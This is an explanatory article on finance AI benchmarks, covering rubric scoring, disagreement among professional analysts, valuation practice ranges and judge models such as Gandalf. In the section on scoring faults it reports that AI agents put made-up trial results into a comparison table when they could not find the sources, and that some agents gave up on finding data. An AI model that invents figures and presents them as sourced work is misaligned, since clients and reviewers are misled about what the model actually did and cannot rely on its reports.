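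The ratio is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the threshold and to test it. It may also rest on little data. If the rated outputs were typical, fewer than 30 of the 172 ratings were for work that scored above 80.

A model can meet most criteria but rarely meet all of them, which helps explain the gap between 58% and 2%. Suppose a rubric has 20 critical criteria and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each one. It will earn about 95% of the points for them, but if the failures are independent, it will meet all 20 only 36% of the time. With a 90% chance on each, the figure falls to 12%. In practice one mistake often causes several failures, so perfect results should be somewhat more common than this, but an average over many criteria will still be much higher than the share of work without a serious error.

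Claude Opus 4.6 typed most of the key values into its spreadsheets as plain numbers instead of formulas, which Lau and colleagues call "absolutely unacceptable" in investment banking. If a banker changed the purchase price in such a spreadsheet, no other figure would update. This fault lowered Claude's score considerably, but Claude still averaged 53.2, five points behind GPT-5.4, and scored highest of all the models on presentation.

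A fault like this can lower a score sharply if enough criteria depend on it. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to model Datadog's purchase of PagerDuty under three ways of paying for it. The agent did the calculations in a separate program and pasted the results into the spreadsheet, and its work scored 22 out of 100.

Invented data is harder to catch. Another task required a table comparing several drugs, with the source of each figure. The agent searched for filings from one drug's maker and found none, so it put made-up trial results in the presentation. If a criterion were whether the table covers every drug, the judge would give credit for the row with the invented results. To withhold that credit, the judge would need the true figures in the rubric or would have to look for the source.

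### Where models lose points

PRBench sorts its finance criteria into seven categories. The tested models did relatively well at following instructions and giving practical advice, but Scale AI names process transparency and auditability, handling uncertainty, and "domain-specific diligence" as consistent weaknesses. Models often reached the right conclusion through reasoning that was incomplete or hard to follow. That is a serious fault for an investment committee, whose members need to trace a valuation back to its assumptions to judge whether it is sound.

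GPT-5 scored highest on financial accuracy and on handling uncertainty, while Gemini 2.5 Pro followed instructions very well despite a lower overall score. The main test used 2025 models without tools, so newer agents may do better, particularly on accuracy.

BankerToolBench also found weaknesses in transparency. The figures below are the best that any of its nine models achieved.

| Category | Best score | Model |
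|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | 66% | GPT-5.4 |
| Client readiness and presentation | 63% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Technical correctness | 57% | GPT-5.4 |
| Transparency and auditability | 53% | GPT-5.4 |
| Risk and compliance | 46% | Claude Opus 4.6 |

The lowest figure is for risk, but it probably has little effect on the total because few criteria concern risk. The one task that asked for a Word document was also difficult, with GPT-5.4 scoring 29.8 and the best models 39.8, though a single task is very weak evidence.

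Lau and colleagues then looked for where GPT-5.4's failed attempts went wrong. A language model identified the earliest clear mistake in each attempt and sorted it into a category that people had helped define. Faulty code or spreadsheet formulas made up 41% of these mistakes. Another 27% were reasoning errors, such as adding $75 million of cost savings to a company's revenue. In 18% the agent gave up on finding data, and in 13% it invented some. The percentages depend on how accurately the model sorted the mistakes, but they suggest that much of the trouble lay in building the files.

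Models also scored significantly higher when bankers explained industry practice and the expected layout, which a colleague would already know. A low score can therefore mean that a model doesn't know a bank's unwritten conventions, even if it could do the analysis.

BigFinanceBench separates the stages of a calculation more cleanly. Software sorts most of its criteria into three groups according to their wording:

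- **Retrieval** is finding the right source and figure, and carries 29.5% of the points.
- **Definition** is settling what a measure includes, and carries 5.8%.
- **Calculation** is working out the result, and carries 63.2%.

One of the benchmark's questions shows why it is misleading that models appear weakest at calculation. It asks how fast annual recurring revenue at Udemy's business division would grow if the company kept 97% of its existing revenue, the rate it reports for large customers, and added $25 million from new ones. Starting from $527.20 million, the company would keep $511.38 million and end with $536.38 million, a rise of 1.74%. The final percentage is worth 10 points, about a third of the total, so an agent that gets only the last step wrong still earns about two thirds of the points for a wrong answer.

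Suppose the agent uses the retention rate for all customers instead. It loses 3 points for the wrong rate and another 21 for the four results that follow from it, even if it does all the arithmetic correctly. Most of the lost points count as calculation, although the agent's mistake was choosing the wrong rate.

Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues therefore looked separately at attempts with full marks for retrieval and definition, and found that most models had similar calculation scores on these. After adjusting for question difficulty, they found differences of about 5 percentage points between models, whereas scores varied by about 50 points between questions. Stronger models stood out mainly by getting full marks for retrieval and definition more often.

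The comparison suggests that models differ more in choosing the right inputs than in arithmetic, although the questions on which an agent finds everything it needs may also have easier calculations. Definition is worth few points itself, but a wrong definition can lose a model many more points later in the rubric.

### Companies that test what they sell

All four benchmarks in the table come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Scale AI and Handshake AI, the company behind BankerToolBench, supply training data to AI developers, while Rogo and Samaya sell AI products to financial firms. A benchmark on which the best models fail almost half the criteria helps these companies promote expert data or specialised products.

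On Rogo's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored within 0.3 percentage points of one another, and each did best on different kinds of question. Choosing a model for each question by the type of work and source would have raised the score by 4.5 points. Rogo concludes that the firms with the best systems for choosing between models will gain the most from AI. The page reporting these results also invites readers to request a demo, so it serves partly as marketing. The finding may well be right, but outsiders can only partly check it because Rogo has published 50 of the 928 questions.

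Samaya also entered its own product, which came first. In its announcement, Samaya reported 50.8% for its system and 49.2% for Claude Fable 5. In the August paper, Zhang and colleagues reported 52.9% for the standard version and 56.0% for a slower, more expensive one. The lead is smaller on the must-have criteria, where the standard version scored 58.5% and Claude Fable 5 scored 57.6%.

Claude Fable 5 used the open-source finance tools, while Samaya's system used the company's own search engine and data index, so the comparison wasn't between models alone. Samaya's experts had also written about 4,300 other questions, which the company keeps for internal development. Tuning a system on those questions would give it an advantage, because it could learn what the same experts tend to put in a rubric. The result is decent evidence that specialised tools help, but it doesn't show that Samaya's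 system would also win on another company's questions.

*Finance AI benchmarks are misleading*, an article in the newsletter The Agentic Analyst, reviewed all 220 rubrics and found faults in 163. In 75, the author judged the fault serious enough that a correct answer could fail. One question asked for Molson Coors' sales volumes, but 52 of its 53 must-have data criteria checked net sales. In a question about Norwegian Cruise Line, 191 of the 199 criteria reproduced one analyst's debt model, so a different but defensible model would fail nearly all of them.

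The author is a former hedge fund analyst and, according to the newsletter, a competitor of Samaya, so the audit needs checking too. Two AI models from different companies reviewed 73 of the rubrics that the author considered broken and 20 that seemed sound, without being told which were which. Both models found a problem in 67 of the 73 and in five of the 20. They disagreed about how serious the problems were. GPT-5.6 Sol judged that 54 of the 73 rubrics would fail a correct answer, while Claude Opus 5 judged that only 29 would. The evidence that many rubrics have faults is therefore stronger than the evidence for how many would fail a correct answer.

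The Agentic Analyst also criticises Samaya for running each system only once. The other three benchmarks in the table ran each model three times. The newsletter adds that the public code gives models 1 March 2026 as today's date, even for a question from before the 2024 US election, so a model can look up what happened next. Zhang and colleagues write that they gave every system the question's own date and left out questions about predicting the future. But a date in the prompt doesn't stop a web search from returning later articles. Only Samaya's system had a date cut-off on the data it searched, and that cut-off applied to the company's own index.

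These faults make the scores in Samaya's hardest category difficult to interpret. The best system met only 33% of the criteria on screening questions, which ask for companies that fit a description, and the audit found faults in all 17 rubrics for these questions. Across the six categories, Samaya's system scored lower where more of the rubrics had faults, with a correlation of −0.96. Faulty rubrics could lower the scores directly. But an open question, such as which companies are the top ten in quantum computing, is hard both to answer and to write a rubric for, so the correlation could arise even if the faults had little effect on the scores. Zhang and colleagues accept that two analysts could give different but equally valid answers to such questions, and suggest that future work collect several rubrics for each question.

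## How far professional analysts agree with one another

Two analysts can disagree about what a memo contains, what it ought to contain, or the company itself, and near-perfect agreement on the first is compatible with sharp disagreement on the other two. Suppose two bankers grade the Norvane memos and give the same 16 verdicts, so that their kappa is 1. If one applies the rubric's weights and the other counts every criterion equally, the first prefers memo A and the second prefers memo B. They may also agree that memo A states and explains a WACC of 8%, even though one of them would have used 9% and written "sell".

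### Whether the work meets a criterion

Experts agree fairly well when a criterion describes what to look for. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced GAUGE, a benchmark in which AI agents build a valuation workbook (a spreadsheet that forecasts a company's accounts and values its shares) and write a short memo. Its qualitative criteria spell out what earns 0, 1 or 2. For example, a memo scores 0 for boilerplate risks, 1 for specific risks, and 2 for risks that are quantified and tied to the workbook's assumptions. Three experts labelled 460 cases under these criteria and agreed with one another on 89.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.85.

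Agreement was lower in a test by several of the same researchers. In *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked three analysts, each with about ten years' experience, whether financial reports met criteria that language models had written. Over 4,052 verdicts, pairs of analysts agreed 81.1% of the time on average, with a mean kappa of 0.622. The criteria covered insight and readability as well as content, and lacked GAUGE's descriptions of each level.

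Raters can fail to agree beyond chance when a criterion only names a quality. Mohsin (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP*, had five annotators rate 1,050 answers about the annual reports of seven large technology companies, scoring each from 1 to 5 on relevance, completeness, clarity, conciseness and factual accuracy. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that handles several raters and ordered scores, ranged from −0.071 to 0.125, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

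The paper calls the annotators experts, but their backgrounds were in engineering and language processing, so the result doesn't show that finance professionals disagree. The five models' average ratings also all fell between 3.92 and 4.08, which left few differences in quality for the annotators to agree on. Still, they couldn't agree on which answers were complete or clear, even though they had practised with a shared scoring guide.

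### Which criteria matter

There is less evidence on whether analysts agree about priorities, and it shows weaker agreement. The bankers who built BankerToolBench struggled to agree on rubrics until they had templates to work from. When three analysts compared FinAutoRubric's rubrics with expert ones, their agreement was barely above chance (Fleiss' kappa of 0.03).

Most studies don't show this disagreement because every rater works from the same rubric. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) has a design that can show it. Its benchmark has 615 questions from 238 business school cases, with rubrics derived from the instructors' solutions. For a subset of the questions, three trained annotators each wrote their own rubric and graded the answer with it before seeing the automated rubric or score.

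Under such a design, annotators can give very different scores even if they read the answer in the same way. For example, one question asks for a valuation of a luxury carmaker at its public offering and for the effect of a sharp currency depreciation. If one annotator's rubric covered only the valuation method and another's covered only the currency, an answer that left out the currency could score 100% on the first rubric and 0% on the second.

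Human scores could therefore vary widely even if each rubric is easy to apply. To check whether the rubrics are hard to apply, the researchers would also need the annotators to swap them and grade the same answers again. If the scores then agreed, the original differences would have come from the choice of criteria.

### What a consensus filter removes

One response to disagreement is to keep only the criteria on which raters agree. Luan and colleagues did this for FinResearchBench II, but the consensus is among three language models, and the analysts served only to validate them. The researchers took 104 real questions from users of a financial research service and collected ten AI reports on each. Language models then wrote 14,450 criteria, which went through two filters:

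| Stage | Criteria left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 14,450 | 100% |
| All three models agree on all ten reports | 3,687 | 25.5% |
| At least one report passes and at least one fails | 2,600 | 18.0% |

The first filter is very strict because a split verdict on any one of ten reports is enough to reject a criterion. In the validation sample, the three models were unanimous on 84.8% of individual verdicts. If their disagreements fell at random, a criterion would have a 0.848¹⁰, or 19%, chance of passing and a 34% chance of failing because of just one report. Many of the rejected criteria are therefore probably usable but failed on a borderline case, such as a report that only partly quantifies a risk.

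Some of the disagreement also comes from the models' limitations. The models split on 616 of the sampled verdicts, and the three analysts were unanimous on 245 of those (40%). The analysts may have recognised something that the models missed, and expert criteria are most valuable in such cases. Luan and colleagues accept the loss of these criteria because they prefer a small, reproducible set to a large, noisy one.

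The filter probably removes more insight criteria than instruction-following ones. When the researchers ran the same judge three times, its verdict changed at least once on 10.0% of the insight criteria and 6.9% of the instruction-following ones. The paper doesn't report how many of each type survived, so the size of the difference is unknown.

The second filter removed 1,056 criteria that every report met and 31 that none met. These criteria do not help to rank the ten products, and removing them left the ranking unchanged. But they could matter a great deal in training, because a model may stop meeting a basic requirement that is no longer rewarded, and a requirement that no current product meets may be the most useful one to teach. Consensus filtering makes scores more repeatable, but it tends to limit them to criteria on which current systems differ and current judges agree.

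### Professionals graded against one another

Analysts disagree even more about the company itself. Lu and colleagues obtained 1,001 valuation workbooks that practising analysts had built for commercial work. These included 137 workbooks on 65 companies, with two or three built independently for each company. For each pair on the same company, the researchers used one workbook as the answer key for the other, then swapped them.

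The comparison covered up to nine figures: revenue forecasts for two years, the implied share price, and six inputs to the discounting, including the weighted average cost of capital (WACC). A revenue forecast passed if it was within 5% of the answer key, a WACC if it was within half a percentage point, and a share price if it was within 10%. The score was the proportion of figures that passed.

In the 108 comparisons with at least three figures, the median score was 0.33, and 92.6% scored below 0.70. Doubling every tolerance raised the median to 0.50, and quadrupling every tolerance raised it to 0.80. With quadrupled tolerances, a share price could be 40% away from the key and still pass, yet a third of the comparisons still scored below 0.70.

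| Figure | Within standard tolerance | Within three times the tolerance | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-free rate | 66% | 90% | 82 |
| Next year's revenue | 47% | 60% | 43 |
| Equity risk premium | 42% | 81% | 86 |
| Tax rate | 32% | 66% | 100 |
| Beta | 27% | 67% | 96 |
| Long-run growth rate | 27% | 47% | 30 |
| Share price | 24% | 53% | 34 |
| WACC | 13% | 56% | 122 |

The risk-free rate is the return on safe government debt, which anyone can look up. The equity risk premium is the extra return that investors expect from shares, and beta scales it to the company. Lu and colleagues conclude that analysts agree less on figures that depend less on the market and more on their own judgment. The pattern is plausible, but each figure has its own tolerance, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. The WACC also combines several of the other inputs, so an analyst who picks a different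 beta will often fail on both beta and the WACC, and one disagreement will count twice.

Some of the disagreement is not about judgment. A third of the comparisons differ on a rate that analysts can look up, probably because some of the workbooks date from different months or use different bonds. Restricting the comparison to workbooks with data from the same fiscal year left the median at 0.33, and none of the 14 share price comparisons among them came within 10%. Those 14 comparisons probably come from only seven pairs of workbooks, since each pair counts twice. Lu and colleagues add that the workbooks may differ in purpose and quality. Two analysts given the same instructions on the same day would probably agree more than these did.

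The differences are still large enough to change a recommendation. The median gap between two analysts' WACCs for the same company was 1.47 percentage points. If one analyst discounts Norvane's cash flows at 8% and another at 9.47%, the first would value the company at €667 million and the second at €535 million. After subtracting debt, the second would value the shares almost a third lower. Analysts agreed only weakly even on how to rank companies by WACC, with a rank correlation of 0.38.

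A criterion that accepts only valuations within 5% of one expert's, like the one for Uber in BankerToolBench, would therefore reject many professionals' valuations. Training on it would teach the model to guess that expert's assumptions.

### Replacing one answer with a practice range

Lu and colleagues' alternative is to accept the span of values that professionals actually use, which they call an envelope. For a WACC, GAUGE builds this practice range in three steps:

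1. Take the WACC in the workbook that the task comes from, and add and subtract 3.74 points. Nine out of ten pairs of analysts differed by no more than this.
2. Take the WACCs from all workbooks in the same industry, and discard the lowest and highest tenth.
3. Keep the values that fall within both ranges.

A value inside the final range earns 100 points. GAUGE extends the range by half its width on each side, and a value in the added parts earns 60.

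Suppose the original analyst valued Norvane with a WACC of 8%, and the middle 80% of packaging workbooks used between 7% and 10.5%. The first step gives a range of 4.26% to 11.74%. The industry range is narrower, so the final range is 7% to 10.5%, and the analysts who used 8% and 9% both earn full marks. The extended range runs from 5.25% to 12.25%, so the memo that reached "buy" by discounting at 4% earns nothing, even though its arithmetic is consistent.

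The range excludes absurd assumptions, but it doesn't identify a sound valuation. At 7%, Norvane's shares are worth €550 million, and at 10.5% they are worth €221 million. Their market value is €370 million, so an analysis can earn full marks whether it recommends a strong "buy" or a strong "sell".

One analyst still has considerable influence. If the original workbook had used 12%, the range would have narrowed to between 8.26% and 10.5%, and the analyst who used 8% would have dropped to partial credit. For the forecast profit margin, GAUGE keeps a single hidden answer from the original workbook and gives full marks within 1.5 percentage points or 8% of it, whichever is greater. The ranges affect few points, because only four of the 56 checks use numerical rules of this type and a typical completed workbook is scored on only one of them.

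Lu and colleagues tested the industry ranges on companies they had left out of the calculation. The ranges contained 82.4% of the analysts' WACCs, 90.2% of their terminal growth rates and between 75% and 85% of their other assumptions. A range that leaves out the top and bottom tenth of its own data contains 80% of that data by definition, so similar shares among new companies are useful evidence that the collection is consistent, but they don't show that its values are sound.

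A range could also have high coverage just because it is very wide. To test for this, the researchers moved each real value up and down by multiples of the typical gap between two analysts and checked whether the shifted value fell outside the range.

| WACC moved by | Rejected |
|---|---|
| 1.47 points | 29.0% |
| 2.94 points | 57.9% |
| 4.41 points | 80.4% |

A WACC that is nearly three percentage points away from a professional's figure thus passes about 42% of the time. Narrower ranges reject more of the professionals' work. Across six assumptions, one narrower version rejected 90% of the values moved by twice the typical gap, but also 44% of the professionals' own values. The trade-off was worse for share prices, where a range based on the original workbook's alternative valuations contained only 53.8% of other analysts' prices.

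### The test with 55 people

If GAUGE measures skill at valuation, experienced people should score higher. Lu and colleagues had 12 senior analysts, 18 junior analysts and 25 finance students complete three tasks each. The participants had the same input files as the AI agents and no internet access, but more time.

| Group | Overall score | Construction checks passed | Judgment checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
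| Senior analysts | 88.3 | 92.5% | 88.9% |
| Junior analysts | 66.0 | 85.8% | 59.1% |
| Finance students | 43.2 | 65.7% | 45.2% |
| Claude Fable 5, the best agent | 53.4 | 93% | 78% |

The lowest-scoring senior got 83.8, and the highest-scoring junior got 76.6. Seniors did nearly as well on judgment as on construction, while juniors scored 27 points lower on judgment. This suggests that the judgment checks measure something people learn on the job.

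The comparison with agents is harder to accept. Claude Fable 5 passed more checks of both types than the junior analysts but scored 12.6 points lower. A pass can earn 60 or 100 points, so the juniors might have earned 100 more often. That can't explain the seniors' scores, because software grades 29 of the 56 checks and each of those is worth at most 60 points. Even with full marks on the other 27, a flawless workbook would score about 79. The result is about the same with a simple average or the paper's nested averages, and leaving out checks that don't apply to a company changes it little.

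Every senior analyst scored above the maximum possible under the scoring rule the paper describes, so that rule can't have produced these results. The human scores may use a different scale. The order of the three human groups could well stay the same after a correction, but the claim that the best agent scores below every senior analyst and most juniors isn't reliable until the scores are corrected.

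### When common practice is wrong

A practice range treats what analysts do as evidence of what they should do. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a value inside the range is only defensible, "which is weaker than being correct". Analysts can share a bias, and a range built from their estimates would include it. For example, the target prices that Bradshaw, Brown and Huang studied implied returns that were 15 percentage points too high on average.

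The human test doesn't resolve this objection. The workbooks, the participants and their seniority labels all came from one commercial provider's network, so the seniors may have scored well partly because they shared the conventions behind the ranges and knew which numbers would look normal, not only because they knew how to value a company.

Models can learn to give typical industry assumptions without learning to analyze the company. When Lu and colleagues gave agents tables of these assumptions, with no figures for the company itself, the agents' valuation-judgment score rose by 4.0 points. The agents also tended to choose round numbers, and 40% of their WACCs were exact multiples of half a percentage point, compared with 12% of the professionals'. A policy that gives 9% for every packaging company would usually pass, even without using any information about the company's debt.

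The range also penalises justified exceptions. If Norvane were close to default, a WACC of 13% might be right, but it would get no credit in the example above. A rubric could accept values outside the range when the memo gives reasons for them, but the judge would then have to decide whether those reasons are good.

These problems are less serious if the range serves only as a screen. A discount rate of 4% should lose points, and a range allows for that without requiring every analyst to use 8%. But GAUGE gives its highest mark for any number inside the range, which is too generous when the number may be a guess. It would be safer to give a few points for a plausible WACC and most of the points for deriving it from Norvane's borrowing costs, capital structure and risk.

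### The ceiling on a judge's agreement with experts

Disagreement among experts also limits how well any judge can appear to perform. Suppose an expert's score for a memo is T + E, where T is the memo's quality as experts in general see it and E is a random error, such as a missed footnote. The judge's score is U + F, where U is its consistent assessment and F is its own random error. The reliability of each scorer is the share of the variation in scores that isn't random:

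R(expert) = variance of T / variance of (T + E)

R(judge) = variance of U / variance of (U + F)

If the errors are unrelated to each other and to T and U, the two scores can only move together through T and U. Their covariance is therefore the covariance of T and U. Dividing it by the standard deviations of the full scores gives the correlation that a researcher observes:

observed correlation = correlation of T and U × √(R(expert) × R(judge))

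Even if the experts' and the judge's scores would correlate perfectly without random error, their observed correlation can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With an expert reliability of 0.7 and a judge that makes no random errors, the maximum is √0.7, or about 0.84. If the judge's reliability is 0.9, the maximum falls to √0.63, or about 0.79, so an observed correlation of 0.75 would be close to the best possible result.

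Researchers can estimate an expert's reliability, R(expert), by having two comparable experts grade the same work, because under these assumptions the correlation between their grades equals R(expert). If the two experts' grades correlate at 0.7, a perfect judge's grades would correlate at 0.84 with each expert's. A judge that agrees with experts more than they agree with one another isn't necessarily better than an expert, because it may just make fewer random errors.

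Roughly the same reasoning applies to yes-or-no verdicts, where kappa equals the correlation if both raters say "yes" equally often. The analysts in FinResearchBench II had a mean kappa of 0.622, which implies a ceiling of about 0.79 for agreement with one analyst. A total score over many criteria should be more reliable than a single verdict, because random errors partly cancel.

The ceiling assumes that the judge and the expert make unrelated errors. If both give too much credit to confident prose, this shared bias will raise the correlation between their scores, possibly above the ceiling. A very high correlation with a single expert is therefore a reason to check for shared biases.

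### Why averaging doesn't settle rival views

Averaging several experts reduces random error. With *k* experts, the variance of E falls to 1/*k* of its size while T stays the same, which gives

R(average) = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

For R = 0.7, three experts have a combined reliability of 0.875, which raises the ceiling to 0.94, and five experts raise it to 0.96. The additional experts are worth paying for if they would all agree after a second look, because their average is then closer to what each would conclude with more care.

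But E can also contain differences that a second look wouldn't remove. The "buy" analyst values Norvane's shares at €417 million and the "sell" analyst at €321 million. The average, €369 million, is almost exactly the market value, which implies "hold", a conclusion neither analyst believes. With more analysts from each side, the average becomes more stable and a judge can match it more closely, so the calculated ceiling rises. But the judge gets no closer to either side's view, and training on the average would teach the policy to recommend "hold" whenever analysts are divided.

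Suppose two groups of analysts grade the same memos, with perfect agreement within each group and a correlation of 0.4 between the groups. If the two sets of scores vary equally, their average has a correlation of √((1 + 0.4)/2), or about 0.84, with each group's scores. A judge that reproduces this average perfectly has the same 0.84 correlation with each group, and adding more analysts to the groups doesn't change it.

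Researchers can distinguish noise from real differences of opinion by asking the same analysts to grade the same memos again a few weeks later. If an analyst's two scores for a memo differ as much as two analysts' scores do, the disagreement is mostly noise, and averaging is appropriate. If analysts repeat their own scores but still differ from one another, the designer should either keep separate scores for groups of analysts with different priorities or choose one group's priorities for the reward to follow and say so openly.

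## How a judge model applies the criteria, and how often practitioners agree

During training, a judge may apply the same rubric to hundreds of attempts, while people check only a small sample of its verdicts. Its mistakes can therefore affect the model being trained long before anyone notices them.

### From a criterion to a verdict

BankerToolBench's judge is a program called Gandalf, which lets a language model inspect the finished files. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, describe how it grades a piece of work:

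1. Gandalf starts once the AI agent has finished, and copies the agent's files so that the judge can't alter the originals.
2. It gives the judge the original request, the agent's closing message, the criteria and some general guidance on banking conventions. It leaves out the weights.
3. The judge chooses which files to open and which calculations to run. It then marks each criterion as met or unmet, with its reasoning and the evidence it checked.
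4. If a verdict is missing, Gandalf asks again about that criterion only. The weights come in afterwards, when the benchmark calculates the rubric score.

For the Norvane criterion "net debt to EBITDA correct at 2.5x", the judge might open the spreadsheet behind memo B, find net debt of €250 million and EBITDA of €100 million, and mark the criterion unmet because the memo gives 2.0x. A banker who doubts the verdict can check the same two cells. It is also sensible to hide the weights from the judge, which might treat a borderline case differently if shown that the criterion was worth ten points.

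GAUGE, the valuation benchmark, also requires its judge to give evidence. Lu and colleagues use the judge for 23 of the 56 checks, and it must cite spreadsheet cells for every score of 0, 1 or 2. A citation makes a mistake easier to find but doesn't prevent one, because a judge can cite the right cell and still misapply an accounting convention.

### Why converted spreadsheets can hide formulas

A simpler kind of judge never opens the files. Software converts them to text, and a language model reads the text. This works for most of a written memo, but a spreadsheet cell has both a formula and a value, and many converters keep only the value. Suppose two workbooks both give Norvane's leverage as 2.5x, and a banker then lowers EBITDA to €65 million to see what losing the largest customer would do:

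| Workbook | Content of the leverage cell | Converted text | Leverage after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | Net debt cell divided by EBITDA cell | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Typed | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Both workbooks convert to the same text, although the second is useless for testing the deal. Lau and colleagues argue that judges of this kind are "fundamentally incapable" of checking whether, for example, a sensitivity table recalculates. An agentic judge can read the formula, or change an input and see whether the table updates.

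Converting a workbook to text causes this problem only if the formulas are lost. GAUGE's judge gets a version that shows the formulas, which is enough to distinguish the two workbooks above, although a long chain of formulas is harder to trace by reading than by recalculating.

### Four judges on the same work

Dücker and colleagues built BankerVerifierBench to find out how often judges are right. They drew 24 of BankerToolBench's 100 tasks at random and took one AI-generated attempt at each. Two practising investment bankers independently marked the attempts against all 2,464 criteria and agreed on 92.1% of them, with a kappa of 0.82. A senior reviewer settled the disagreements and corrected other labels where necessary. Under the final labels, the attempts met 66.3% of the criteria.

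A judge that marked every criterion as met would therefore be right 66.3% of the time without opening a file. To avoid rewarding this, Dücker and colleagues use a score called F1, which here measures how well a judge identifies unmet criteria:

F1 = 2C / (2C + M + A)

C is the number of unmet criteria the judge catches, M is the number it misses, and A is the number of met criteria it marks as unmet (false alarms). The judge that always marks "met" catches no unmet criteria, so it scores 0. In an average run with Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap Google model, Gandalf caught 716 of the 831 unmet criteria, missed 115 and raised 111 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.864.

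The researchers compared Gandalf with three existing judges, all using the same model:

| Judge | What it examines | Wrong verdicts | Cost for all 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | The original files, in whatever order it chooses | 9.2% | $9.81 |
| Archipelago | The files converted to text | 10.3% | $46.73 |
| AutoRubric | A log of the agent's actions, without the files | 11.1% | $80.92 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | The files, through a planned sequence of steps | 18.5% | $53.25 |

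Archipelago made only about one more mistake per hundred verdicts than Gandalf, and the difference in F1 (0.852 against 0.864) could be due to chance. Such a small gap is surprising if converted spreadsheets hide so much. One reason is probably that many criteria don't depend on formulas. For these, the judge checks whether a figure matches the source, a required section is there or a tab has the right name.

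But opening the files didn't help much even on criteria that require tracing a value from one sheet or file to another, where it should have. Gandalf was wrong on 15.4% of these, Archipelago on 14.5% and AutoRubric on 14.1%. A judge that can read a formula evidently still needs to trace it to its source. Gandalf did better than Archipelago on calculations, with 7.0% wrong against 9.0%.

The criteria closest to an investment memo concern disclosures and whether written claims fit the analysis. Archipelago was wrong on 8.0% of these and Gandalf on 10.3%, a difference of about three verdicts out of 129. So there is little evidence that an agentic judge grades written memos more accurately than one that reads text. The reasons to use an agentic judge are its performance on spreadsheets and its lower cost.

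The near-tie also depends on the model. With GPT-5.4, Gandalf's F1 rose to 0.892 while Archipelago's fell to 0.765, mainly because Archipelago raised far more false alarms. GPT-5.4 may have been less likely to give credit for something missing from the converted text.

The comparison has two limits. Only Gandalf received the banking guidance, so the judges differed in more than how they read files. The researchers also work for the company that built Gandalf. But RewardKit, which another team developed at about the same time on similar principles, came within 0.012 of Gandalf's F1 with each of four models and cost 24% to 44% less. The advantage thus seems to come from letting the judge explore the files, which other programs can do equally well.

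### Guidance, tools and the number of criteria per session

Gandalf's guidance is one file of banking conventions and inspection rules that applies to every task. Gandalf's data tools let the judge look up market prices and company filings. Dücker and colleagues switched the guidance and the tools on and off and found no clear effect of either on accuracy, with F1 staying between 0.873 and 0.881. With the guidance on, the judge marked criteria as unmet 2.2 percentage points more often, so it caught more failures but also raised more false alarms.

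The tools may have been redundant, because the agent had already downloaded much of the relevant data into the folder that the judge inspected, and many criteria state the expected value. For example, the judge doesn't need the accounts to apply a Norvane criterion that states "2.5x". If the criterion required only that "leverage is correct", the judge would have to find net debt and EBITDA itself, and this experiment gives little evidence of how well it would do that.

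A judge can also grade either one criterion or many per session. AutoRubric grades each criterion separately so that no verdict can influence the next, but it has to reread the agent's whole log every time. With GPT-5.4, grading a single task this way cost $189. Gandalf can grade many criteria in one session and reuse what it has already read. With 64 criteria per session, its F1 was 0.858 and grading all 24 tasks cost $9.87. With 16 per session, F1 was 0.880 and the cost was $25.72, and with four, F1 was 0.870 and the cost was $71.85. These results make it hard to justify a separate session for each criterion.

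These costs matter more in training than in a benchmark. At the prices in the table, grading 1,600 attempts would cost about $650 with Gandalf and $5,400 with AutoRubric. A newer judge model doesn't always perform better. As Gandalf's judge, GPT-6.1 Sol had an F1 of 0.849, while the older and cheaper GPT-5.4 Mini had an F1 of 0.883.

### Repeated votes and panels

Running the same judge several times and taking the majority vote removes some of its mistakes. GAUGE runs its judge five times on each check and uses the lower score if there is a tie. If each vote had an independent 10% chance of being wrong on a yes-or-no question, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

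Votes from one model aren't independent. When Lu and colleagues repeated the whole five-vote procedure, only 2.2% of the results changed, yet the judge disagreed with the consensus of human experts on 13.3% of the cases they checked. Most of those disagreements must be stable, so more votes from the same model wouldn't correct them. Similarly, in BankerToolBench's own validation, Gandalf's accuracy varied by just 0.4 percentage points between runs, but it was wrong on nearly 12% of criteria.

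A panel of different models is more likely to catch such mistakes, which is presumably why Samaya takes the majority verdict of three models and BigFinanceBench averages the scores of two. When Lu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rescore 96 workbooks that Claude Opus 4.8 had already judged, the two models gave the same score on 73.5% of checks and differed by no more than one level on 92.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol was stricter by 5 points on average, but it ranked the agents in nearly the same order and put the same one first, ahead of the model from its own developer, OpenAI.

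Uniform strictness wouldn't affect training under GRPO, because taking 5 points off every memo leaves the advantages unchanged. The disagreement on a quarter of individual scores could, because it may change which of two similar memos scores higher. A panel of judges helps with this only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. If they all accept a plausible but wrong WACC, their agreement gives false confidence.

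### Judges compared with practitioners

The usual test of a judge is whether it agrees with practitioners about as often as they agree with one another. The table shows three such tests, with kappa in brackets. For BankerVerifierBench, the judge is Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash, and its figures are calculated from the counts in the paper.

| Test | Verdicts | Judge and final label | Two experts with each other | One expert and final label |
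|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankerToolBench | 1,356 | 88.2% (0.76) | 84.6% (0.69) | 90.9% (0.82) and 85.8% (0.72) |
| BankerVerifierBench | 2,464 | 90.8% (0.79) | 92.1% (0.82) | Not reported |
| GAUGE | 460 | 86.7% (0.81) | 89.4% (0.85) | Not reported |

GAUGE's kappas give partial credit for near misses on its three-level scale, so they aren't comparable with the others.

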